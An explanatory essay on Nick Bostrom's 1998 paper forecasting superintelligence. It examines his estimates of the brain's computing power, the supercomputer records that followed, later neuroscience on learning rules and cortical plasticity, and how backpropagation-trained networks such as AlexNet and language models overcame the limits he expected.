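# Bostrom's 1998 argument that neuroscience can supply superintelligence's software

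## The 1998 paper and its estimate of when hardware would match the brain

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century. He wrote the short paper in 1997 at the London School of Economics. By "superintelligence" he meant an intellect much smarter than the most gifted people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, judgement and social skills. It could be a single computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue in a dish, and it might or might not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a conversation with them.

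An early version, Bostrom (1997), is dated 10 December 1997 and already contains the same hardware figures and dates. The paper appeared in a futures-studies journal in 1998, and the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted it in 2006. Bostrom added four postscripts between October 1998 and March 2008. He was arguing that people should take an early date seriously, but in the last postscript he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%, all things considered. He also explained there that he had chosen the words "the case for" deliberately and that one could also outline a case against.

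The argument has four steps:

1. Computers will soon be fast enough. Matching a human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second ("ops"). The best supercomputers should reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.
2. Engineers can take the software from the brain. They can build networks that learn from experience, as a child does, once neuroscience has found the brain's basic principles, which Bostrom guessed would take about fifteen years.
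3. Superintelligence will follow human-level AI quickly. Faster chips alone would make such an AI think faster, AIs would help to design better AIs, and engineers could copy a skill that one system had learned straight into another.
4. People will want it. Every improvement along the way brings profit or military advantage, so development will probably continue even if nobody can guarantee that the result is safe.

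Bostrom also used hardware to answer sceptics who had concluded that AI was hopeless because research stalled in the 1970s and 1980s. He replied that researchers in those decades had worked with machines of about 10^6 ops, comparable to an insect's brain, and had achieved roughly what an insect can do. If weak computers caused the failure, computers as powerful as the human brain would remove the cause. This argument therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

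### Two ways of counting the brain's operations

The brain works through neurons, cells that send and receive signals. When the signals reaching a neuron push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. There the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths. Many neuroscientists regard these changes as the main way the brain stores what it learns.

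For his upper estimate Bostrom counted the signals that cross synapses:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom wrote the result as 10^17 ops, in effect treating each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems highly redundant, with large pools of neurons often having to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He considered a higher figure because whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and a simulation with time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would need ten times the computing power. He kept 10^17 because the other numbers in his estimate already seemed too high to him. A tenfold error would have moved the date by only three to five years.

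The lower estimate, 10^14 ops, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with computer vision in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and researchers understand it better than almost any other neural tissue. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina makes these million detections about ten times a second, equivalent to 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the estimate to 10^14.

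That budget allows each of the brain's 10^11 neurons 1,000 operations per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons without simulating each cell. Programmers could write such a shortcut for the retina because they knew what its circuits were for. In 1998 nobody knew that for most of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does most of its higher processing. Bostrom recognized that if engineers can find the shortcuts only by first building a working brain, the shortcuts will arrive too late to help with the first human-level AI. The lower estimate is therefore only partly about hardware, because it gives the computing power that would be enough for someone who already understood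 the brain well.

The estimate also depends heavily on how one scales from retina to brain. Moravec scaled by size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by number of neurons and got 10^13. With the round numbers in his 1998 chapter (100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), the same method would give only 10^12. Bostrom defended the extrapolation by arguing that edge detection is a low-level task, which evolution has presumably optimised more than higher thought. The cortex should then be at least as redundant as the retina, and 10^14 would, if anything, be too high.

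### The projection from 1997

Bostrom used Moore's law to turn these figures into dates. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom preferred to read the law as a claim about computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since that is what matters to someone building an AI. He tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

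The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 ops. The number of doublings needed to reach a target is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to that speed. For 10^14 ops the ratio is about 67, which requires just over six doublings and would take about six years at the faster pace or nine at the slower.

| Target (ops) | Doublings from December 1997 | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Published dates |
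|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | – |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.35 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

The paper gives 2015 and 2024 as the dates for 10^17, but the arithmetic fits the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17. Bostrom probably rounded the number in the text but calculated the dates from the full product. The difference is only a year or two.

The dates for the upper estimate have a more serious weakness. Both fall after 2012, the end of the fifteen-year period beyond which Bostrom wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power. He expected new materials, stacked chips and massively parallel machines to keep growth going, but he admitted that showing something is physically possible does not show when it will happen.

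### What the supercomputers did

Both forecasts came true on the usual measure. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, well past the lower estimate and near the early end of his range. Five years earlier he had been more optimistic, expecting IBM to have a machine of over 10^15 ops around 2005.

The later records come from the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. China's Sunway TaihuLight came close to Bostrom's rounded upper estimate in June 2016, with 9.3 × 10^16 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the unit that has replaced ops). The American Summit passed it in June 2018 with 1.22 × 10^17 (TOP500, 2018). By 2020, Japan's Fugaku had passed the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, reaching about 4 × 10^17 according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*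 (2020). The record in November 2026 was 2.198 × 10^18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), or about 22 times Bostrom's rounded upper estimate.

Growth slowed over time. Taking the published speeds at face value, the record doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005, every 17 months from 2005 until Summit, and every 23 months between Summit and LineShine. In 2018, TOP500 noted that the combined computing power of all 500 machines was growing much more slowly than it had until 2013. Bostrom's fifteen-year limit on Moore's law was a good guess, and his upper dates held because growth in the early years was close to his faster pace.

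These records are hard to compare with the 1998 estimates because they use different units, and no fixed rate converts one into another. The ranking uses High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. LineShine's score is for sustained double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers (TOP500, 2026). Bostrom's upper estimate counts bits crossing synapses, and Moravec's counts instructions in a vision program.

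Even for a single machine, the score depends heavily on the test. On the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026), LineShine scores 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack and 7.92 × 10^18 on a test that permits less precise arithmetic. On HPCG, which depends much more on how fast a computer can move data in and out of memory, it scores 2.2 × 10^16, which is the highest HPCG score in the world but still below Bostrom's upper estimate.

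This matters because a brain simulation has to move a great deal of data. Bostrom thought speed, not memory, would be the bottleneck in simulating the brain neuron by neuron. But Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Bostrom's forecast of raw speed was right, but raw speed can overstate a computer's ability to do a brain's work.

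### The lag that AI laboratories were supposed to face

All these dates are for the best experimental supercomputers. Bostrom expected leading AI laboratories to have the same computing power within ten years of them, or sooner if funders came to appreciate what human-level AI could do. Moravec's economic reason for a delay was that a $20 million machine was too useful for scientific calculation to be tied up in making one artificial human, "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

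Counting ten years from Blue Gene/L and from Summit gives deadlines of 2015 for the lower estimate and 2028 for the upper. Hardware that could meet the upper estimate was available well before 2028. By 2020, on Carlsmith's figures, a single Nvidia V100 chip delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, so a thousand of them would nominally supply 10^17 FLOP/s for roughly $10 million, counting only the chips. This comparison is again generous, because the V100 figure is for low-precision arithmetic, which is enough for most AI work. By the same count, Summit's roughly 26,000 V100s already supplied 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about twenty times its official score.

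AI companies have since overtaken the scientific centres. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the research group Epoch AI estimates installed AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a later Nvidia chip. One H100 performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, which puts the total near 1.5 × 10^22, or 150,000 times the upper estimate of 10^17. The chips have many owners and no single system runs on all of them, but about a hundred are nominally enough to reach the upper estimate.

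Only 27 new machines entered the supercomputer ranking in November 2026, the fewest in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. Bostrom's assumption of a lag was reasonable for the 1990s, when much AI research ran on personal computers. He also said it would fail if funders came to appreciate the potential, which they did.

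### Carlsmith's review and later estimates

The most thorough attempt to determine whether 10^14 to 10^17 was the right target is Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, given the right software.

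He lists Bostrom's upper estimate among nine similar multiplications by different writers, with results between about 10^12 and 10^17. They differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate each writer assumed. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because they all share one method, and if that method is wrong, they are all unreliable.

Carlsmith thinks many of the firing rates are too high, including Bostrom's 100 signals per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 per second, and the recordings may favour the most active cells. Energy also limits the average rate. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Using that rate in Bostrom's multiplication,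 and changing nothing else, lowers the result from 2.5 × 10^17 to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, which removes most of the gap between the 1998 paper's two estimates.

The corrected estimate is still uncertain, because reproducing a signal may take more than five operations. Nobody knows how much detail a model must include about how a neuron combines its inputs and what makes it fire. Carlsmith allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions alone. The low end assumes a very simple model of the neuron. The high end is enough for a detailed model of its electrical behaviour, though his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would consider that much detail excessive. His top figure matches Bostrom's, but for quite different reasons. He gives less weight to calculations like Moravec's, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because it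 is unclear how much computing it takes to copy everything the retina does. Some recent artificial networks that imitate retinal cells point to higher numbers.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would do, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He stresses that the right software "may be very hard to create" and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also distinguishes the computation needed to run a system from the computation needed to train it, which Bostrom's estimates leave out. One image-recognition network needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

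Newer work has not changed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number but raises it to about 3 × 10^16, give or take a factor of 100, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature, and notes that there is no canonical answer. Estimates for emulating a brain's biology go much higher, ranging from 10^15 to 10^30 in a 2008 study quoted in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), but copying the biology is a different task from matching what the brain can do.

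*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is the one clear outlier. It gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s and a single figure of 6.24 × 10^18, which is nearly three times LineShine's Linpack score. The range is based on the fastest rate at which a neuron can physically fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, so Carlsmith's objection to Bostrom's figure of 100 times a second applies even more strongly here.

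## The software argument: learning rules, starting structure and sensory input

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program, and Bostrom did not expect anyone to write that program by hand. His example of the manual approach was CYC, an encyclopedia-like store of knowledge with software that draws inferences from it. A team had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb. Bostrom thought such systems might be good for certain practical tasks but would hardly convince a sceptic that superintelligence could arrive in the foreseeable future. In the December 1997 version, he had said more bluntly that if writing programs by hand were the only way forward, it would not be absurd to believe that human-level AI will never happen.

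Bostrom proposed a bottom-up approach in which engineers would build a machine that learns as a child does, by interacting with adults and the objects around it. The machine would need suitable learning rules (formulas for how experience changes the connections between its neurons), an adequate initial architecture (the structure it has before it learns anything) and a rich stream of sensory input.

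Bostrom considered the sensory input easy to provide. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed, and robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine act on what it perceived. In the 1997 version, he also wrote that any one sense would probably be enough, since people born blind or deaf still develop normal intelligence. He looked to neuroscience for the learning rules and the architecture.

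### Why backpropagation would not do

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and it learns by changing those strengths. Most practical networks in the 1990s used some form of backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the correct output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections to reduce it.

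Bostrom objected that the brain does not appear to learn by backpropagation. He also thought the method worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, because training time rose steeply with size. Finally, backpropagation needs to be told whether each output neuron's activity was too high or too low, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few well-defined tasks.

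Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, so it does not need an error. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, each with a connection strength of 0.5. If the first input is active (1) and the second is silent (0), the output is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose the correct output is 0.2, and each rule scales its steps by a learning rate of 0.1.

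| Rule | Change to the active connection | New strength | Output next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Error-driven | 0.1 × 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hebbian with a reward of −1 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The silent connection stays at 0.5 in every case. The Hebbian rule moves the output further from 0.2 because it uses no information about what the output should be. It only strengthens the neuron's response to a pattern it already responds to, which helps a network learn regularities but not correct mistakes. The error-driven rule moves the output in the right direction, but it has to be given the correct output, 0.2. Backpropagation extends this rule to neurons in the inner layers, which have no correct output of their own. The last row shows a simple form of reward-based learning, in which the whole network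 receives a single signal of good or bad. This signal is much easier to provide than a separate error for every output, but it does not show which neurons caused a bad result.

Bostrom did not think Hebbian learning was enough. Nobody had explained how it could produce everything the brain learns, such as structured long-term memories. He expected that the brain also used reward-based learning and maybe rules that nobody had discovered yet. Even so, he thought the number of learning rules would be very small, "maybe as few as two or three", and that neuroscientists were not far from knowing them. His only support for so low a number was that it seemed plausible.

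His claims about scaling were weaker still. In 1997 Bostrom called Hebbian learning "perfectly scaleable" because each update involves only two neurons, however large the network. That is true of the computation needed for one update, but it does not show how many updates a network needs before it can do anything useful. The computation for one pass of backpropagation also grows only in proportion to the number of connections, so neither rule has an advantage per step. In the revised text, Bostrom says only that Hebbian learning might scale better. Researchers later used backpropagation to train networks vastly larger than a few thousand neurons.

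### Can one part of the cortex do another's work?

Bostrom recognised that his argument would face a serious problem if human intelligence depended on a huge amount of genetic hardwiring, with each mental function resting on its own "hopelessly complicated inborn architecture" built up over evolution. A few learning rules would then achieve little, and neuroscientists would have to decipher the brain one function at a time.

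His main evidence against this was cortical plasticity, the ability of one part of the cortex to take over work usually done by another. He cited a 1997 review by Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, who argued that the developing human cortex is largely free of structures dedicated to particular subjects. On their account, genes make certain areas likely to specialise in certain tasks, but the specialised circuits develop through experience. Bostrom added that when a child's cortex is damaged early in life, even extensively, other areas can often compensate.

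He also relied on three experiments, two of them on newborn animals. Mriganka Sur and colleagues (1988) operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory pathway. Some neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to the orientation of a line or the direction of movement, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary (1991) transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch cortex of newborn rats. The transplants developed barrels, clusters of cells that correspond to individual whiskers and normally occur only in touch cortex. Bostrom wrote that visual cortex can take over the functions of touch cortex, but this experiment showed only that it can develop the same anatomical pattern.

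In the third experiment, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) used magnetic pulses to disrupt small regions of the brain while people who had been blind from an early age read Braille. Pulses over the visual cortex caused reading errors, but they did not disrupt the sense of touch in sighted people. The blind readers' visual cortex was therefore contributing to the task.

Bostrom admitted that plasticity has limits. People who lose the hippocampus, an older structure deep in the brain, can no longer learn new facts or remember new events, and no other region takes over. He also wondered whether losing certain small regions of the cortex at birth might permanently prevent some higher ability from developing.

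The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer challenged the usual reading of such evidence in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). According to *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives a new input (or, in the motor cortex, gains a new output), performs a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and passes on the result in a way that supports new behaviour. Makin and Krakauer do not think research on blindness has shown all three. The visual cortex may receive weak signals from touch and hearing in everyone, and these signals may simply become stronger when vision is absent. Some visual areas may also process shapes or objects regardless of which sense is used to perceive them.

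Several findings in the review by Xiao and colleagues fit this interpretation. An area that responds to visual movement in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Connections between early visual areas follow the map of the visual field, even in people born without eyes. If each area has its task from the start and only the source of its input can vary, the initial architecture contains more than Bostrom hoped.

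Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, take the opposing view that young cortex can acquire a wide range of functions. The best evidence comes from language. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to spoken sentences, and more strongly when the grammar is more complex. Blind people with stronger responses also do better on grammar tests. Grammar is hard to see as a visual task that has switched to another sense. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's test as a reasonable definition of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain results like these. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* entry treats the question as unresolved.

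New evidence from infants gives Bostrom some support. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2024; final version March 2026) compared brain scans of 475 infants about two weeks old with scans of 50 sighted and 30 blind adults to see which areas' activity rises and falls together at rest. In sighted adults, the secondary visual areas are more closely coupled with areas for hearing, touch and movement than with the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in reasoning and planning. The reverse is true in blind adults, and the infants resembled them. This suggests that seeing helps to create the pattern found in sighted adults. But the infants' primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups, and the journal's editors pointed out that the study cannot separate the effects of seeing from those of normal brain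 maturation.

Both camps agree that an area's connections strongly influence what it becomes. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* (2024) notes that molecular signals lay down the brain's main long-distance pathways before birth. It also cites the rerouting experiments as evidence that changing a pathway is enough to change what an area responds to. In the ferrets, surgery provided a pathway that genes would normally have provided elsewhere. Plasticity is therefore good evidence that a patch of cortex does not need its own detailed inborn program, but much weaker evidence that the brain as a whole needs little inborn structure, because somebody still has to work out which areas to connect.

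### How uniform is the cortex?

If the cortex repeats one basic circuit, neuroscientists need to decipher that circuit only once. Bostrom quoted Edward White, who wrote in *Cortical Circuits* (1989) that all cortical systems have the same layers and vertical connections and that different species have equivalent neurons. White found that the similarity extended "even to the specific details of cortical circuitry". Bostrom took this as a sign that inborn differences between areas play a fairly small part in what the adult brain can do.

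Neuroscientists now discuss this idea under the name "canonical microcircuit". According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), the standard wiring diagram comes from recordings and cell staining in the visual cortex of cats, and researchers assume it applies to other areas and species. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same loops and layer-specific connections in many cortical areas, but still describes the degree of uniformity as an "enduring question".

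Two studies from 2026 found differences in the neurons themselves. Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*, analyzed recordings from 483 neurons in slices of marmoset primary visual cortex and prefrontal cortex. In the upper layers, a typical excitatory neuron needed 85 picoamperes of current to fire in the prefrontal cortex but only 25 in the visual cortex. One class of inhibitory neurons needed less current in the prefrontal cortex (about 78 picoamperes) than in the visual cortex (about 175). White's claim that cortical neurons are physiologically equivalent therefore looks too strong for primates. However, the animals' median age was about five years, so experience could have produced some of the difference.

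Srivastava, Djama and colleagues (2026), in *Lhx2 Regulates Distinct Dendritic Architecture of Pyramidal Neurons across Primary Sensory Areas*, traced a difference between two areas of the mouse cortex to before birth. Neurons in the visual cortex have shorter and less branched input fibres than comparable neurons in the touch cortex. In the embryo, the cells that produce the visual neurons contain less LHX2, a protein that controls the activity of other genes, than the cells that produce the touch neurons. When the researchers raised the level of LHX2 in the visual cortex's cells, the resulting neurons grew slightly more branches. This specialisation is inborn, but Bostrom could accommodate it, because changing the amount of one protein is closer to adjusting a setting on a common design than to creating a separate design for each area.

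### The short time that evolution had

Bostrom also argued that the changes that took humans intellectually beyond other apes happened over too brief a period for evolution to have stored much specific knowledge in the additional cortex. He concluded that the human advantage probably comes from changes to a few basic parameters.

Bostrom anticipated an objection about whales and dolphins, which have much larger cortices than humans but no human-level abstract thought or language. He based the claim about language on an experiment with two dolphins in a divided pool. One dolphin learned to operate a mechanism that released fish on both sides, then changed places with a dolphin that had never used it. The second dolphin took just as long to learn, on average, so the first had apparently not explained how to use it. This is weak evidence, because failing to pass on one piece of information does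 not show that dolphins have no language.

Bostrom conceded that a large cortex is not enough, but replied that the missing ingredient could be very simple. Humans might have an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, which would be of no use to a dolphin. He thought it more likely that the human cortex has some structures that other animals lack, but that these too result from small genetic changes. The existence of animals with a large cortex but without human intelligence therefore doesn't rule out a simple recipe for that intelligence. The recipe could still be hard to follow, because an engineer with the right learning rules and enough neurons might set one parameter wrong and build a system that, like a whale's brain, is large but lacks human intelligence.

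In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) agrees that the last evolutionary step to the human brain was probably small. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. But he thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting as far as the mouse, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years. Bostrom's argument from the short time evolution had applies only to what humans added to the ape brain. His machine would also need an adequate substitute for whatever older structure human learning relies on.

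Zador argues that this older structure accounts for much of what animals can do. A spider hunts from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their biological parents. Learning, too, often builds on inborn foundations. A rat has to learn the layout of each new place, but its brain is ready to form maps the first time it leaves the nest. Humans fit Bostrom's picture best because they spend unusually long learning.

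Yet Zador's own calculation rules out the worst case that Bostrom feared. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters and can hold at most about 1 gigabyte. Zador assumes 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits:

10^11 × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes

The genome cannot contain a complete wiring list, so it must contain far more compact rules for growing the wiring. A gigabyte of rules could still be extremely complicated, and the calculation gives only an upper limit.

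Zador and his colleagues later showed that compact wiring rules can let a network perform well before it is trained. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they trained a network of about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller one, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network calculated how strongly to connect them. A large network wired this way recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a randomly wired network and about 98% for a fully trained one. On a harder task with colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76% before training, against 89% when fully trained.

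The innate ability did not always help with other tasks. A network that started with the wiring for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. The researchers also needed a way to solve the task before they could find the compact rules, because they obtained those rules by repeatedly training the large network on the task and fitting the small network to the result.

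### The "wild guess" of fifteen years

Bostrom concluded from this that engineers might need very little information from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would find it in about fifteen years, by 2012. He meant only enough understanding of the brain's basic principles to implement them on a computer, without necessarily imitating the biology.

He defended the number by pointing out that computational neuroscience, which studies the brain as a system that processes information, had barely existed fifteen years earlier, in 1982. He also expected better instruments, including electrodes that record from many neurons at once, connections between neurons and chips, more selective drugs, improved scanners and faster computers for simulations. These were good reasons to expect faster progress, but they did not show how far neuroscientists still had to go. Unlike his hardware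 forecast, his software forecast had no numerical target or measured rate of growth.

Even if little information is needed, it does not follow that scientists will find it soon. A rule that takes only 100 bits to write down, about as much as a dozen typed characters, is one of roughly 10^30 possible rules of that length. A good experiment can eliminate a great many candidates at once, but the time the search takes depends on how well experiments can tell the candidates apart, which the length of the rule does not determine. Bostrom's recipe makes the search harder because its parts have to work together. If a network fails to learn, the cause could be the learning rule, the architecture or both.

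Bostrom made his case considerably more optimistic after December 1997, but both versions of the paper give the same guess. This confirms that he did not derive the number from the argument.

| Point | December 1997 | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of learning rules in the brain | No estimate | Perhaps two or three |
| Share of adult specialisation that comes from self-organisation and sensory input | A considerable part | The greatest part |
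| Information needed from neuroscience | Fairly limited | Possibly very limited |
| What engineers could do with it | Begin to implement the brain's principles | Implement them |
| Time needed | Fifteen years | Fifteen years |

In the revision, Bostrom was more optimistic in some ways, but he also weakened the claim about Hebbian scaling and warned that engineers might have to design a considerable part of the cortical architecture by hand. Both versions also give an earlier date in the discussion of hardware, where Bostrom wrote that enough knowledge of the cortex to use Moravec's efficient shortcuts might be available between 2004 and 2008.

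Bostrom (2000) was more cautious in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He again recommended learning from the brain and described the result as a system with a toddler's ability to learn. He reported good models of the primary visual cortex and progress on the brain's basic learning rules, but acknowledged that scientists were "still far from understanding higher-level thinking". This time he gave no date for the neuroscience. He wrote that the software timeline was harder to analyse rigorously than the hardware timeline, and asked readers only to take seriously the possibility that everything required would be in place within fifty years.

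## What happened by 2012 and after: where AI's software came from

By 2012, the year Bostrom had guessed, neuroscientists had refined the Hebbian rule but had not settled how the brain learns. Experiments in the 1990s had drawn attention to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. A neuron therefore comes to favour inputs that predict its own activity. Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012), in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, called this a simple and elegant algorithm, but asked whether it happens in the intact brain, since most experiments had used tissue in a dish. The rule varied with the type of synapse and the age of the animal, and it probably needed a chemical signal to switch it on. Costa, Watt and Sjöström (2013), in *How to train a neuron*, described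 an experiment in which spike timing changed what neurons in a living rat's visual cortex responded to.

Knowledge of the initial architecture was no further along. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean wrote that forty years of research had produced no consensus on what computation the supposed standard circuit of the cortex performs. They suggested that the cortex may contain many different building blocks whose similar anatomy hides differences in fine wiring and learning rules. If so, the anatomical uniformity that Bostrom relied on is weak evidence of how many designs an engineer would have to copy. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom wrote that a full understanding of the brain was "a very long way off", though he still thought that understanding its basic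 principles might be enough.

Research since then has made "two or three" learning rules look too few. Chou, Dudek and colleagues (2026), in *The diversity of the plasticitome*, describe many rules that differ from synapse to synapse. In the visual cortex, for example, the same pattern of stimulation strengthens connections between excitatory neurons but weakens their connections to a class of inhibitory cells. Another rule became known only after Bostrom's date. According to *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026), a long electrical pulse in a hippocampal neuron's input branches can strengthen inputs that were active within several seconds of it, and a single trial can be enough to make the neuron respond to a particular place. Nobody knows how widely the brain uses this rule.

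Bostrom's guess that Hebbian learning works together with reward has held up better. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) reviews rules in which a chemical signal of reward or novelty affects whether the joint activity of two neurons changes the synapse between them. Many of the brain's learning rules may turn out to be versions of a few such formulas with different settings, but an engineer would still need to know those settings.

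### How backpropagation overcame its limits

The breakthrough of 2012 came from backpropagation. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. The network had about 650,000 neurons, over a hundred times as many as Bostrom thought backpropagation could handle. It learned from 1.2 million labelled images in under a week on two graphics chips. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

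Graphics chips do many multiplications at once, which suits neural networks, and the internet supplied far more images than researchers had in the 1990s. Better network designs also helped. Backpropagation passes an error signal back through the layers, multiplying it by the slope of each neuron's response. For the S-shaped response common in the 1990s, the slope is never more than 0.25, so ten layers can shrink the signal to 0.25^10, or about a millionth, of its original size, leaving aside the effect of the connection strengths. AlexNet's neurons had a slope of 1 whenever they were active, so this shrinking did not occur along active paths. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, processes all the words in a passage in parallel, which made it practical to train on very long texts.

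Bostrom described the networks of his time fairly, but he blamed the learning rule for problems that came largely from the computers and network designs. His point that weak hardware contributed to AI's early failures also applied to backpropagation.

AlexNet still needed people to label its images. Language models avoid this by learning to predict the next word of ordinary text:

1. The training program takes a sentence that somebody has already written, such as "She put the kettle on the stove", and gives the network everything except the last word.
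2. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the real next word, which gets a target of 1, while every other word gets 0.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the connections to reduce the differences.

With a vocabulary of only four words, the calculation might look like this:

| Possible next word | Network's probability | Target | Error | Adjustment |
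|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | Raise |
| table | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Lower |
| shelf | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Lower |
| moon | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | Lower |

Each output gets its own positive or negative error, which is the detailed feedback that Bostrom could not see how to provide outside a few specialised tasks. "Table" was a sensible guess despite its error, and over many texts the corrections balance out once the network's probabilities match how often each word actually follows. Real models predict fragments of words and choose among tens of thousands or more. A trillion fragments of text provide almost a trillion prediction exercises, and nobody has to label them.

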